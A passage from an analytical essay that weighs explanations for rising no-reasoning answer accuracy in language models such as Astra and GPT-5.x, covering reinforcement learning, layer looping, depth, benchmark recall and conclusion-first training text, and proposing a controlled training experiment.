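Reinforcement learning, which has a model practise on problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers, could also improve immediate answers. The model writes out its reasoning during practice, but it uses the same parameters when it answers immediately. If training also favoured shorter reasoning, it would resemble the method of Deng and colleagues, who gradually deleted the written steps until a small network could multiply without writing them out.

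The architecture may also have helped. Subramani suspects looping, because a second pass through the early layers would give the network another chance to retrieve a fact after the first pass had determined which fact was needed. Subramani reports that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent, and says that neither recurrence nor training against chain of thought is responsible. Subramani doesn't accept this as an explanation, because something specific must allow the network to complete more steps.

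Depth alone can't account for much of the long-term rise in scores. GPT-4 got 17% of Greenblatt's competition problems right, and OpenAI's chief scientist says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If Astra's 77% is for the same problems, GPT-4 must have failed to use much of its depth, or Astra must do much more useful computation in each layer. Scores for immediate answers were also rising before Astra, from 21% for GPT-5.1 to 27% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for GPT-5.5.

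Models may still be recalling answers to the published benchmarks. Greenblatt checked how accuracy varies with difficulty for Claude models from 2025, but a model trained in 2026 may have seen more of the same problems with their answers. Models can't have recalled the answers to Subramani's new questions, though they do recall the individual facts needed to answer them.

Recall is the hardest explanation to separate from text order, because training on an answer key rewards memorizing the answers as much as deriving them. Random arithmetic problems avoid this difficulty, but a model could have learned arithmetic from worked solutions as well as from bare results.

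None of the tests of Astra, Opus 4.5 or the other large models varies the order of the training text, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from conclusion-first passages. Measuring that would require training two models with the same architecture on the same documents, with every answer placed before its solution for the first model and after it for the second. If conclusion-first text teaches silent derivation, the first model should do better when both have to answer new problems immediately. Giving both models the same reinforcement learning would then show whether the difference lasts through the later stages of training.

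The scores are also a little old. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, about ten weeks after Astra's release. The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra was so large that we can't safely assume newer models have the same limits.
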